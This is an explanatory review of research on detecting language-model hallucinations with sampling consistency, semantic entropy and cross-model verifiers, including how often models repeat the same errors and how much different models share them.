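Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with something irrelevant, such as the random numbers used in sampling. They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception or its reasoning fails systematically.

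Their tests nevertheless counted errors of every kind, because the labels recorded only whether an answer was right. The 0.79 therefore probably understates how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a large share of all errors. As evidence, they cite a classifier trained on the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The classifier could in principle detect other kinds of error, yet its AUROC was only 0.69. This evidence is weak because the classifier had only 400 training examples per dataset and may have done badly for other reasons.

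Within this scope, the methods are useful because they detect guessing without an answer key. When asked what the stard10 protein does, LLaMA 2 70B described its role in the cell's skeleton in one sample, in genetic recombination in another and in fat metabolism in a third. A user who knows nothing about the protein can see from these replies that the model is guessing. Semantic entropy also needs no labelled examples of errors, whereas the trained classifier became less accurate on types of question it hadn't seen in training.

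### False alarms

Answers can differ even when all of them are correct. Suppose a user asks for a prime number between 10 and 20, and ten samples give 11 three times, 13 three times, 17 twice and 19 twice. The entropy is 1.37 nats, well above the 0.80 in the sotorasib example. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies semantic entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variety in the possible answers rather than from missing knowledge. A detector meant to find missing knowledge will therefore raise false alarms on open-ended questions. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) note in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* that scores based on a model's token probabilities can also fail to distinguish ambiguity from missing knowledge.

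Mistakes in grouping can make correct answers look inconsistent. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The reference answer was 1998, but semantic entropy flagged the model's answer as a confabulation. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups. If ten samples split evenly between the two, the entropy would be 0.69 nats, almost as high as in the sotorasib example.

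For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would combine the BSkyB answers, but it could hide real disagreement because the method compares each new answer with only one member of each group. If that member is "1998", both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" would join its group even though they contradict each other.

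Other grouping methods have similar trade-offs. Some represent each answer as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and group answers whose embeddings are similar enough. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) sets the similarity cut-off at 0.75, based on an evaluation by native speakers. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) compares embeddings with NLI on questions about medical images. Embeddings often worked better for short answers, while NLI worked better for full sentences. A detector's score therefore depends partly on how its designers determine whether two answers mean the same thing.

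SelfCheckGPT has a related weakness. If a sentence contains a true but minor detail, most of the other 20 versions may leave it out. A language model that judges whether each version supports the sentence will then answer "no" most of the time, and the true sentence will get a high score.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Some later tests found much weaker performance. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. A detector that measured how many claims five samples had in common reached an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.69 for asking the model to evaluate its own answer. Semantic entropy, which should be higher for wrong answers, was higher for correct ones.

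*BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.60 for semantic entropy and 0.58 for the best imitation of SelfCheckGPT. A new detector that combines 31 signals, including semantic entropy, reached 0.82 in its best run. The comparison probably favours the new detector, because its developers ran the test and reported its best result. Even so, both studies suggest that the 0.79 from 2024 does not hold for every model and set of questions.

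Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) tested larger models in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* They drew ten samples per question and compared several ways of scoring them with scores based on the token probabilities of a single reply. These are the AUROCs of the best score of each type for two of their four models:

| Dataset | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten samples | Gemini 2.5 Pro, token probabilities | GPT-4o, ten samples | GPT-4o, token probabilities |
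|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath (maths) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| OpenR1-Math (maths) | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA (factual questions) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Across all four models, the best sampling score ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. These figures are slightly inflated, because Chauhan and colleagues picked the best score for each dataset after seeing the results. The models are also much weaker than the strongest ones available in late 2026.

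Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. A detector that uses ten extra replies has to generate them all and then make between 10 and 55 comparisons of meaning. Token probabilities come with the original reply without extra computation, and they beat the best sampling score in half of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Seven of those ten combinations used GPT models. On SimpleQA, however, token probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Pro were little better than guessing.

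Other low-compute detectors use the model's hidden states. Gautam and colleagues describe semantic entropy probes, small models that estimate semantic entropy from hidden states without repeated sampling. EigenScore, which *CausalGaze* (2026) uses as a baseline, still needs several samples but compares their hidden states instead of their texts.

Ermilova and colleagues trained a detector that needs only one reply from the model it is checking. It combines token probabilities with an estimate, based on hidden states, of whether a larger model would have chosen the same words. The estimate helped most clearly with medical questions and programming, while results in maths were mixed. Such detectors work only if the user can see inside the model, which companies selling access to their models often don't allow.

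### How much room is left for improvement

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) asked whether a better formula could get much more out of the same samples. They showed that many existing methods start from the same table. With ten samples, the table has ten rows and ten columns, and each cell contains a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly one answer implies another. Semantic entropy uses these numbers to group the answers. A simpler method subtracts the average of all the cells from 1. If the ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 and the NLI model makes no mistakes, 49 + 4 + 1 = 54 of the 100 cells contain a 1 and the rest contain a 0, so the average is 0.54 and the score is 0.46.

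To estimate the best possible performance, Xue and colleagues trained a neural network, which can learn a wide range of formulas, on tables labelled with whether the model's answer was correct. They tested three models on two datasets, and in all six combinations the best existing method came close to the network's AUROC. They concluded that self-consistency alone left little room for improvement, and got better results by adding answers from a second model.

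The ceiling is only an estimate, because the network may have missed a better formula, and it applies only to what the table contains. Chauhan and colleagues compared the same samples in several ways, including exact matches, embeddings and semantic entropy, and trained a classifier to combine the results. The classifier beat the best single sampling score in 19 of 20 cases, but the average gain in AUROC was only about 0.03. It also needed labelled examples, although 100 were often enough.

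When every sample agrees, a better formula can't help, because an accurate NLI model fills the whole table with ones whether the answers are right or wrong.

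## Errors a model repeats every time

The idea that a model's mistakes vary was still a hypothesis in 2022. That year, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, researchers drew 200 answers to each question at temperature 1 and found that the entropy of those answers partly separated right answers from wrong ones. But larger models wrote many different correct solutions to programming problems, so the researchers doubted that entropy would remain a reliable measure as models grew.

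Tan and colleagues studied self-consistent errors, their name for wrong answers that a model repeats each time it is asked the same question.

### How often models repeat an error

Tan and colleagues start with the answer a model gives under greedy decoding. If that answer is wrong, they draw fifteen more samples at temperature 0.5 and use an NLI model to compare their meanings. They call the error self-consistent if all sixteen answers mean the same thing, and inconsistent if even one differs.

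An error is unlikely to meet this definition unless the model strongly favours the wrong answer. If each sample has an 80 percent chance of repeating the error, all fifteen will repeat it only 4 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent at a 95 percent chance and 86 percent at a 99 percent chance. The number of errors that meet the definition also depends on how many samples are taken. In tests on four models, that number fell steeply over the first few samples and levelled off after about ten.

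The questions came from SciQ, a set of science questions, and TriviaQA. Tan and colleagues tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. These are the counts for TriviaQA:

| Model | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Self-consistent share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23,560 | 1,124 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23,838 | 2,884 | 11% |
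| Llama 3.1 8B | 17,835 | 4,831 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,165 | 3,819 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31,076 | 2,303 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27,987 | 6,531 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18,475 | 4,837 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17,963 | 5,100 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11,796 | 4,824 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent errors become much rarer as models grow, while self-consistent errors hold steady or even increase. On TriviaQA, self-consistent errors increase only among the smaller models, then level off or fall above about 8 billion parameters. From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, self-consistent errors fell by 21 percent and inconsistent errors by 54 percent. In both families, self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors at every step up in size.

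### What a unanimous answer is worth

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. An evaluator then asks it each question repeatedly and finds that it gives the same answer every time on 630 of the questions it got right and 60 of those it got wrong.

| | Unanimous | Not unanimous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Wrong | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

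Of the 690 unanimous answers, 630 (91 percent) are right. A user who accepts only unanimous answers does much better than one who accepts everything, and a detector that flags all non-unanimous answers catches 240 of the 300 errors. It misses the other 60, or 20 percent, because those wrong answers are unanimous.

Now suppose a better model makes only 150 errors but still repeats the same 60 every time. The share of errors that pass doubles to 40 percent. If 90 percent of the model's right answers are still unanimous, the AUROC of the detector's simple flag falls from 0.85 to 0.75.

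A user who looked only at unanimous answers would not notice the decline. Of the better model's unanimous answers, 765 are right and 60 are wrong, which makes 93 percent right, slightly more than before. But 85 percent of all its answers are right, so a unanimous answer is only 8 percentage points more likely to be right than its average answer, compared with 21 points for the weaker model. The pattern is similar but milder for Llama 3.1 on TriviaQA, where the share of errors that pass rises from 21 percent for the 8B model to 32 percent for the 70B model.

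### How detectors perform on repeated errors

To compare detectors fairly, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each combination of model and dataset. The errors were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. The two sets matched in their number of errors and their number of correct answers.

They tried four kinds of detector on four models. The simplest averages the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "True". The third is semantic entropy, computed from ten samples. The last is a probe, a small neural network they trained to recognize wrong answers from the model's hidden states.

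| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ: inconsistent errors | Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ: self-consistent errors | All models and datasets: inconsistent errors | All models and datasets: self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

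All figures are AUROCs. Semantic entropy has the largest drop, mostly because self-consistent errors by definition have an entropy of zero or close to it, so the detector can do little better than tie them with correct answers. If every error and 92 percent of the correct answers had zero entropy, the AUROC would be 0.46, the figure for Llama-3.1-8B. An AUROC below 0.5 therefore means that some correct answers varied while the errors did not, not that semantic entropy has a further defect.

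The drop for token probabilities is also partly expected, because a model that repeats an answer fifteen times usually assigns its tokens a high probability. The probe's drop is more informative because the probe doesn't use the other samples. It suggests that self-consistent errors resemble correct answers inside the model as well as in its output. The gap was wider when Tan and colleagues trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on the other. In that test, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ was 0.91 for inconsistent errors and 0.73 for self-consistent ones. An AUROC of 0.73 is still well above chance, so the hidden states contain some evidence of these errors that more sampling would not reveal.

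Simhi and colleagues studied hallucinations in which a model gets a question wrong despite knowing the answer. Models were highly certain in 9 to 43 percent of these cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty (semantic entropy was one). *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) had found a similar range, 10 to 40 percent. In both studies, models tended to be more certain of correct answers than of hallucinations, but many correct answers had low certainty. A stricter certainty threshold would therefore let fewer hallucinations through but flag more correct answers.

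### Whether detectors measure consistency or correctness

Ganesh and colleagues tested the distinction on 16 open models from six families by changing the prompt instead of drawing random samples. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they put six worked examples in 50 different orders. For Med-HALT, which contains medical questions, they put the answer options in 20 different orders. Wiki-FACTOR, in which a model picks the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, had neither examples nor listed options to reorder, so they used ten automatic paraphrases.

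An answer counted as consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt had at least an 80 percent chance of producing the same choice. With 20 versions, that requires about 18 to agree.

Reordering the answer options barely changed accuracy but often changed individual answers. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct both got about 35 percent of the Med-HALT questions right, but reordering changed 61 percent of Llama2-13B-Chat's answers and only 31 percent of Llama3-8B-Instruct's. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the two models as equals, although Llama3-8B-Instruct's errors are much more likely to persist when the options are reordered.

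Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across prompts, while Med-HALT had far more errors that appeared only some of the time. TruthfulQA's design probably explains much of this difference, since its questions target beliefs that many people repeat online. But Med-HALT may also have received the harsher test, because reordering its answer options changes the question a model has to answer, while reordering TruthfulQA's worked examples does not.

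Ganesh and colleagues then computed four detector scores for each model's answers. For each score, they compared the average for right answers with the average for wrong ones, and the average for consistent answers with the average for inconsistent ones. They tested whether the differences had the same direction across the 16 models. Four scores on three benchmarks gave 12 comparisons of each kind. At the 5 percent significance level, the scores distinguished consistent from inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but right from wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, where errors tend to persist, none of the four scores significantly separated right from wrong answers.

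The exception was a score based on SelfCheckGPT. On Wiki-FACTOR, it separated right from wrong answers more clearly than consistent from inconsistent ones. This version asked the model whether its chosen answer was correct instead of comparing samples. The other three scores didn't use repeated samples either, so the study does not directly test the sampling methods of Manakul, Farquhar and their colleagues.

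A test on averages also cannot measure how well a score sorts individual answers, as an AUROC does. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may have more predictive power than their test detected. They tested models including GPT-J, OPT and Llama 2, which are years older than current models, and used only multiple-choice questions.

Multiple-choice questions limit how well any detector can score, because a model can guess correctly. In Althoubi's example, Gemma-3-12B answered 39 percent of a set of four-option science questions correctly. If it guessed at random on every question it couldn't otherwise answer, it got only 18 percent right without guessing, and more than half of its correct answers were luck. No score based on the model's own output could distinguish those lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even an ideal detector would reach an AUROC of only about 0.74. Some of the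 detectors' difficulty predicting correctness may therefore come from the benchmarks.

### Results from newer models

Ding measured how often high agreement coincides with errors on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option questions in the natural sciences. Ding counted agreement as high when at least 80 percent of the samples gave the same answer.

| Model | Majority answers that were right | High-agreement answers that were right |
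|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% |

GPT-4.1 reached high agreement on 77 percent of its answers, and 48 percent of those were wrong. Together with its overall accuracy, these figures imply that about 83 percent of its right answers and 71 percent of its wrong ones had high agreement. Accepting only high-agreement answers would therefore raise accuracy by about four percentage points over accepting every answer. In each company's family, the larger model in the table gave answers that agreed with each other more often than the smaller model's did, but this agreement was a weaker sign of correctness.

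Errors with high agreement also persisted when different people ran the test. The GPT-4.1 results came from students who wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. On 28 percent of the questions, every student who ran the model got a wrong answer with high agreement. Ding's Claude results are less certain because they rest on 48 questions with ten samples each, drawn without control over temperature.

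On an easier test, unanimous answers were almost always right. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models five attempts at each of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. The six larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, each gave the same answer all five times on 89 to 95 percent of the questions. Ku concludes that when these models make a mistake, they typically choose the same wrong answer all five times.

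The counts for GPT-5 only partly support this. It got about 28 questions wrong on its first attempt, and a majority vote corrected 18 of them, so at most ten could have been unanimous errors. Even if all ten were, about 99 percent of its unanimous answers would have been right. But GPT-5 was right 97 percent of the time on its first attempt, so its unanimous answers could be only slightly more accurate than that.

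Difficulty may matter for longer tasks too. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measured how many different sequences of actions AI agents took when they repeated a task. On easy tasks, Gemini, Llama and GPT-5 were 7 to 17 percentage points more accurate when they worked consistently. On hard tasks, 52 of 61 consistent results were wrong under the study's scoring. But the researchers defined a hard task as one on which the models averaged less than 40 percent, so most results would be wrong whether or not they were consistent. After the researchers adjusted for difficulty, more consistent behaviour still went with better results for three of the four models. The exception was Claude, which was consistent and correct on most tasks.

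### When a model agrees with its own review

Many systems have a model check its own work, and the check can look reassuring if the model applies the same standard when producing the work and when checking it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured this kind of agreement in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked a model to produce something with a particular property and then asked the same model whether its output had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then tried to solve it. They corrected each score for chance with the same formula as kappa.

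They then compared these scores with how often the models made known medical mistakes. Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) had collected the mistakes for *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* from simulated consultations in which language models played both patient and doctor. In one, the "doctor" suggested an antidepressant and said there were no major interactions, although the patient was taking ibuprofen and the combination raises the risk of bleeding. A language model turned each mistake into a single question, and medical experts confirmed 211 of them.

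Models that agreed more with their own reviews made more of these mistakes, even after Mancoridis and Hitzig controlled for accuracy on a standard medical exam. They estimate that a model with a consistency score 0.2 higher has about 25 percent higher odds of making a given mistake. They call this the consistency dilemma, because developers want consistent models for automated work.

The link holds only between models. Within a single model, the medical concepts it applied most consistently were no more prone to mistakes than the others (*p* = 0.66). The finding might therefore help a hospital choose between models, but not help a doctor decide which of a model's answers to trust. It is also weak evidence about repeated sampling, since Mancoridis and Hitzig measured something else.

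Other reasons for caution are that the comparison between models covers only ten models and that one test accounts for much of the link. In that test, a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges its own work. Many of the medical mistakes are also omissions, such as a missing safety warning, so the test may measure a model's tolerance for incomplete answers more than its consistency. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistency from a model's tendency to approve whatever it is shown.

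The models might also have ranked differently if the questions had been chosen from different models' failures. Proniakin and colleagues kept a question only if GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro failed it, and could make it harder if both passed. The questions are therefore unusually difficult, and GPT-5.2, the best of the models they tested, got only 53 percent right.

### Why models repeat errors

Some repeated errors probably come from mistakes that are common in the training data. Tan and colleagues give the example of a model that names aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal. The right answer is magnesium, but many blogs and informal articles also say aluminium. In the study by Ganesh and colleagues, Llama3-8B-Instruct named Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger during the US civil rights movement. Claudette Colvin had done so nine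 months earlier, but her story is much less well known. A model that learns to predict text can come to favour the popular version, and further samples will mostly repeat it.

Other errors involve concepts that are easy to confuse. When the Earth is between the Moon and the Sun, the Moon is full, but one model in Tan and colleagues' study repeatedly answered "a new moon". Familiar phrases can also lead to errors. Asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, Llama3-8B-Instruct answered that the mouse would probably ask for a glass of milk, which is the plot of a popular picture book. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers based them on interpreting individual cases afterwards.

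The order of the answer options can also make a model's answer look more stable than it is. Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions twice and drew 50 samples for each order. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35 percent. A model may choose option C in every sample partly because of its position, and repeating the same prompt would not reveal this.

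Training may turn an occasional error into a constant one by concentrating probability on the model's most likely answer. If training raises the probability of a wrong answer from 80 to 99 percent per sample, the chance that all fifteen samples give that answer rises from 4 to 86 percent. Greedy decoding would give the same wrong answer before and after training. Ding suggests that training on human feedback could have this effect, which would fit GPT-4.1's high agreement and ordinary accuracy, but does not test this.

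In related work, Althoubi found that wrong answers match more often when a model reasons. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA, the chance of a match rose from 65 to 77 percent with reasoning on. Agreement also became a slightly worse guide to correctness, with its AUROC falling from 0.95 to 0.92 on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 0.87 to 0.81 on other benchmarks. The model's weights stayed the same, so the change must come from the reasoning it writes before answering. The experiment therefore doesn't show what training does, although a model learns how to reason during training.

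Some apparent errors may be faults in the answer key. When asked for Americans who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics, Llama3-8B-Instruct named Richard Feynman and Enrico Fermi, which TruthfulQA's key marks as wrong. Fermi was born in Italy but became a US citizen, so the answer is at least defensible. Ding also found GPQA questions that seemed ambiguous or mislabelled. If a model consistently gives a right answer that the key marks as wrong, a study will count it as a self-consistent error, so checking the key matters most for these errors.

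A model that repeats an error closely resembles the American doctors who had learned the same broad concept of schizophrenia. Researchers traced the doctors' habit by comparing them with British psychiatrists, but the causes of a model's error are harder to trace. Tan and colleagues point out that this would require access to the model's full training data, which most companies do not release.

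## Checks from outside the model

A second AI model might expose errors that the first makes every time, much as the British psychiatrists exposed their American colleagues' habit. But both models may have learned the same mistake, in which case someone has to check the answer against something other than another model's output.

### Asking a second model

Xue and colleagues compared a model's answers with those of a second model, the verifier. Each model answers the question ten times at temperature 1. An NLI model measures how strongly each of the first model's answers implies each of the verifier's, and subtracting the average from 1 gives a cross-model score. They combine this with the same kind of score computed among the first model's own answers.

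Suppose a model wrongly answers "aluminium" ten times when asked for the lightest widely used structural metal. Its samples all agree, so their disagreement score is 0, the same as for a correct answer repeated ten times. A verifier model can help separate these two cases. If the verifier answers "magnesium" seven times and "aluminium" three times, the cross-model score is 0.7, and the average of the two scores is 0.35. If the original answer is correct and the verifier matches it nine times out of ten, the average is only 0.05.

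Using Llama-3-70B as the verifier raised AUROC by about 0.10 on two question sets and 0.07 on a third. Even a weaker verifier helped when Llama-3-70B was the model being tested.

To save computation, Xue and colleagues also designed a version that calls the verifier only when agreement among the first model's answers is moderate. This version accepts high-agreement answers without checking them, so an error that the model repeats every time never reaches the verifier. A system meant to catch repeated errors would do better to use its verifier calls on the unanimous answers. The version also reduces computation only modestly, since keeping 95 percent of the improvement meant calling the verifier for 72 to 87 percent of the questions.

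A verifier can also read the first model's answer instead of writing its own. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) measures how improbable the answer's tokens are according to the verifier. This takes one pass through the text and no extra samples. Gorbett designed the method for errors that a model makes with confidence.

Tan and colleagues give the verifier the question and the first model's answer, then train a probe on the verifier's hidden states. They average this probe's score with the score of a probe on the first model. For self-consistent errors, this raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.08 when they trained and tested the probes on the same dataset, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they used different ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87 when they trained and tested on the same dataset.

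The verifier's size mattered more than its model family. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the probe alone had an AUROC of 0.87 on self-consistent errors. A 3-billion-parameter verifier from the same family left it at 0.87 and one from the Llama family raised it to 0.88, while verifiers with 70 billion parameters or more raised it to 0.94 or 0.95. Larger models know more trivia, so much of the improvement may come from the verifier's knowledge rather than its independence. A user with access to the larger model could ask it the question directly.

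### How rare is a shared repeated error?

Tan and colleagues built their probe because they had noticed that models rarely repeat one another's self-consistent errors. For the questions on which Qwen2.5-7B made such an error, they counted how often each of five other models made the same error every time. The overlap ranged from 5 percent for Llama 3.1 70B on TriviaQA to 29 percent for Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ.

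Whether that is rare depends on the comparison. The models wrote free-form answers, so two unrelated mistakes would almost never match. Suppose the second model got half of these questions wrong and spread its errors evenly over 20 plausible answers. A single reply would match Qwen2.5-7B's error 2.5 percent of the time, and sixteen replies in a row would match far less often. The models must therefore share sources of error. The count also leaves out near misses, such as the same wrong answer in 15 of 16 replies.

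However, an overlap of 5 to 29 percent is useful for catching errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, a model gave unanimous answers to 690, and 60 of those were wrong. If a second model unanimously repeats 5 to 29 percent of the 60 errors, the check misses between 3 and 17 of them. If it also confirms 90 percent of the 630 right answers, then 97 to 99 percent of the answers that both models give are right, up from 91 percent. But the check also casts doubt on the other 63 right answers.

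### Do stronger models share more errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured overlap in models' errors on a much larger scale, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

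Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had neither in common. Using a regression on the first leaderboard, Kim, Garg and colleagues estimated how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate is about 14 percentage points higher for two models whose accuracy is one standard deviation above average than for two average models. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points. Some similarities had no obvious cause. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

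Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure with the same form as kappa. They define chance agreement as the agreement expected between two independent models with the observed accuracies and errors spread evenly across the wrong options. If two models are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions, they would both be right on 64 percent by chance and choose the same wrong option on about 1.3 percent, so chance agreement is about 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 75 percent, the score is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

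Researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Difficult questions did not seem to explain the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Faulty answer keys might explain some of it, since accurate models would all give the right answer to a mislabelled question and all be marked wrong.

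Stronger models can be more likely to give the same answer when both are wrong, yet still give the same wrong answer to fewer questions overall. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 15 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer to half of those, or 7.5 percent of all questions. Two stronger models might both be wrong on 6 percent and match on 70 percent of those, or 4.2 percent of all questions. The stronger models' agreement would be more trustworthy in absolute terms, even though comparing their answers would miss a larger share of the errors they make together.

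Later work finds large overlaps in other tasks. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and the average errors of any two models correlated at about 0.65 once the researchers limited the influence of extreme items. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Two samples from one model had almost uncorrelated deviations from that model's average, so repeated sampling removed the random error but left the shared error. Removing the 5.5 percent of reference answers that the researchers flagged as possibly wrong made little difference.

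*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because errors can match when events are unpredictable as well as when forecasters share a misjudgment. For example, if two forecasters both sensibly give a coin toss a 50 percent chance of heads, their errors will be identical whichever way it lands.

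Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same option on 10 of 14 questions, about twice the rate expected by chance. For GPT-4.1 and the larger Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 6 of 12, a difference that chance could explain. These samples are too small to show whether stronger models share more errors. The evidence that they do comes mainly from the two 2025 studies, which tested models that are now old, mostly on multiple-choice questions.

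### What a mixed panel gains

Models with correlated errors can still do better together than one model sampled repeatedly. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers answer each question once. Their most common answer was then used to choose among 12 solutions written by one of the four, Qwen3-235B. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, this method chose a correct answer 57 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the most common answer among Qwen3-235B's own samples. On 674 olympiad problems, the rates were 73 and 65 percent. On the GPQA science questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

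Liu also counted how often all four models agreed on the same wrong answer, an error that no comparison among them can reveal.

| Question set | Most common answer was right | All four gave the same wrong answer | Share of the panel's errors that were unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 97.3% | 1.4% | 52% |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 95.6% | 0.4% | 9% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 4.0% | 15% |
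| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 3.0% | 5% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 14.3% | 26% |

The last column follows from the other two. On the easiest set, the panel made few errors, but about half of them were unanimous. The high figure for MMLU-Pro needs some caution because the way Liu ran the questions may have caused some of the errors. Liu's panel got only 46 percent of those questions right, although one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85 percent alone in a test reported in Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026).

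Chen measured how often every model in a pool fails on the same question, because voting cannot produce the right answer in those cases. All 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3 percent. The average correlation, the figure researchers usually report, can therefore make a panel look safer than it is. When Chen removed the answer options from the GPQA questions, all the models failed together on 12.7 percent of them. With options, at least one of many models is likely to guess right, so multiple-choice tests understate joint failure.

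When several models all get a question wrong, they usually don't all choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 tested models got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option on only one of these questions, and 36 agreed on a wrong option on six more. A user who compared the models' answers would have had some warning on most of the others.

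In some subjects, disagreement between models gives much less warning of error. On questions about Colombian law, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the 90.5 percent the best model scored alone. The weaker models probably also lowered the majority vote's score.

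Evaluators often try to avoid shared errors by choosing models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps. They had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, reading the verdicts from the models' hidden states with simple probes. If two models each accept a share *p* of false statements and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then

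chance that both accept a false statement = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. By the formula, if each model accepts 20 percent of false statements, this should reduce joint acceptance from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. If each model instead accepted 15 percent and the correlation stayed at 0.36, joint acceptance would fall to 6.8 percent. In the experiment, mixing families lowered joint acceptance from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one kind of probe but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. A more accurate verifier is therefore often a better choice than a less accurate one from another company.

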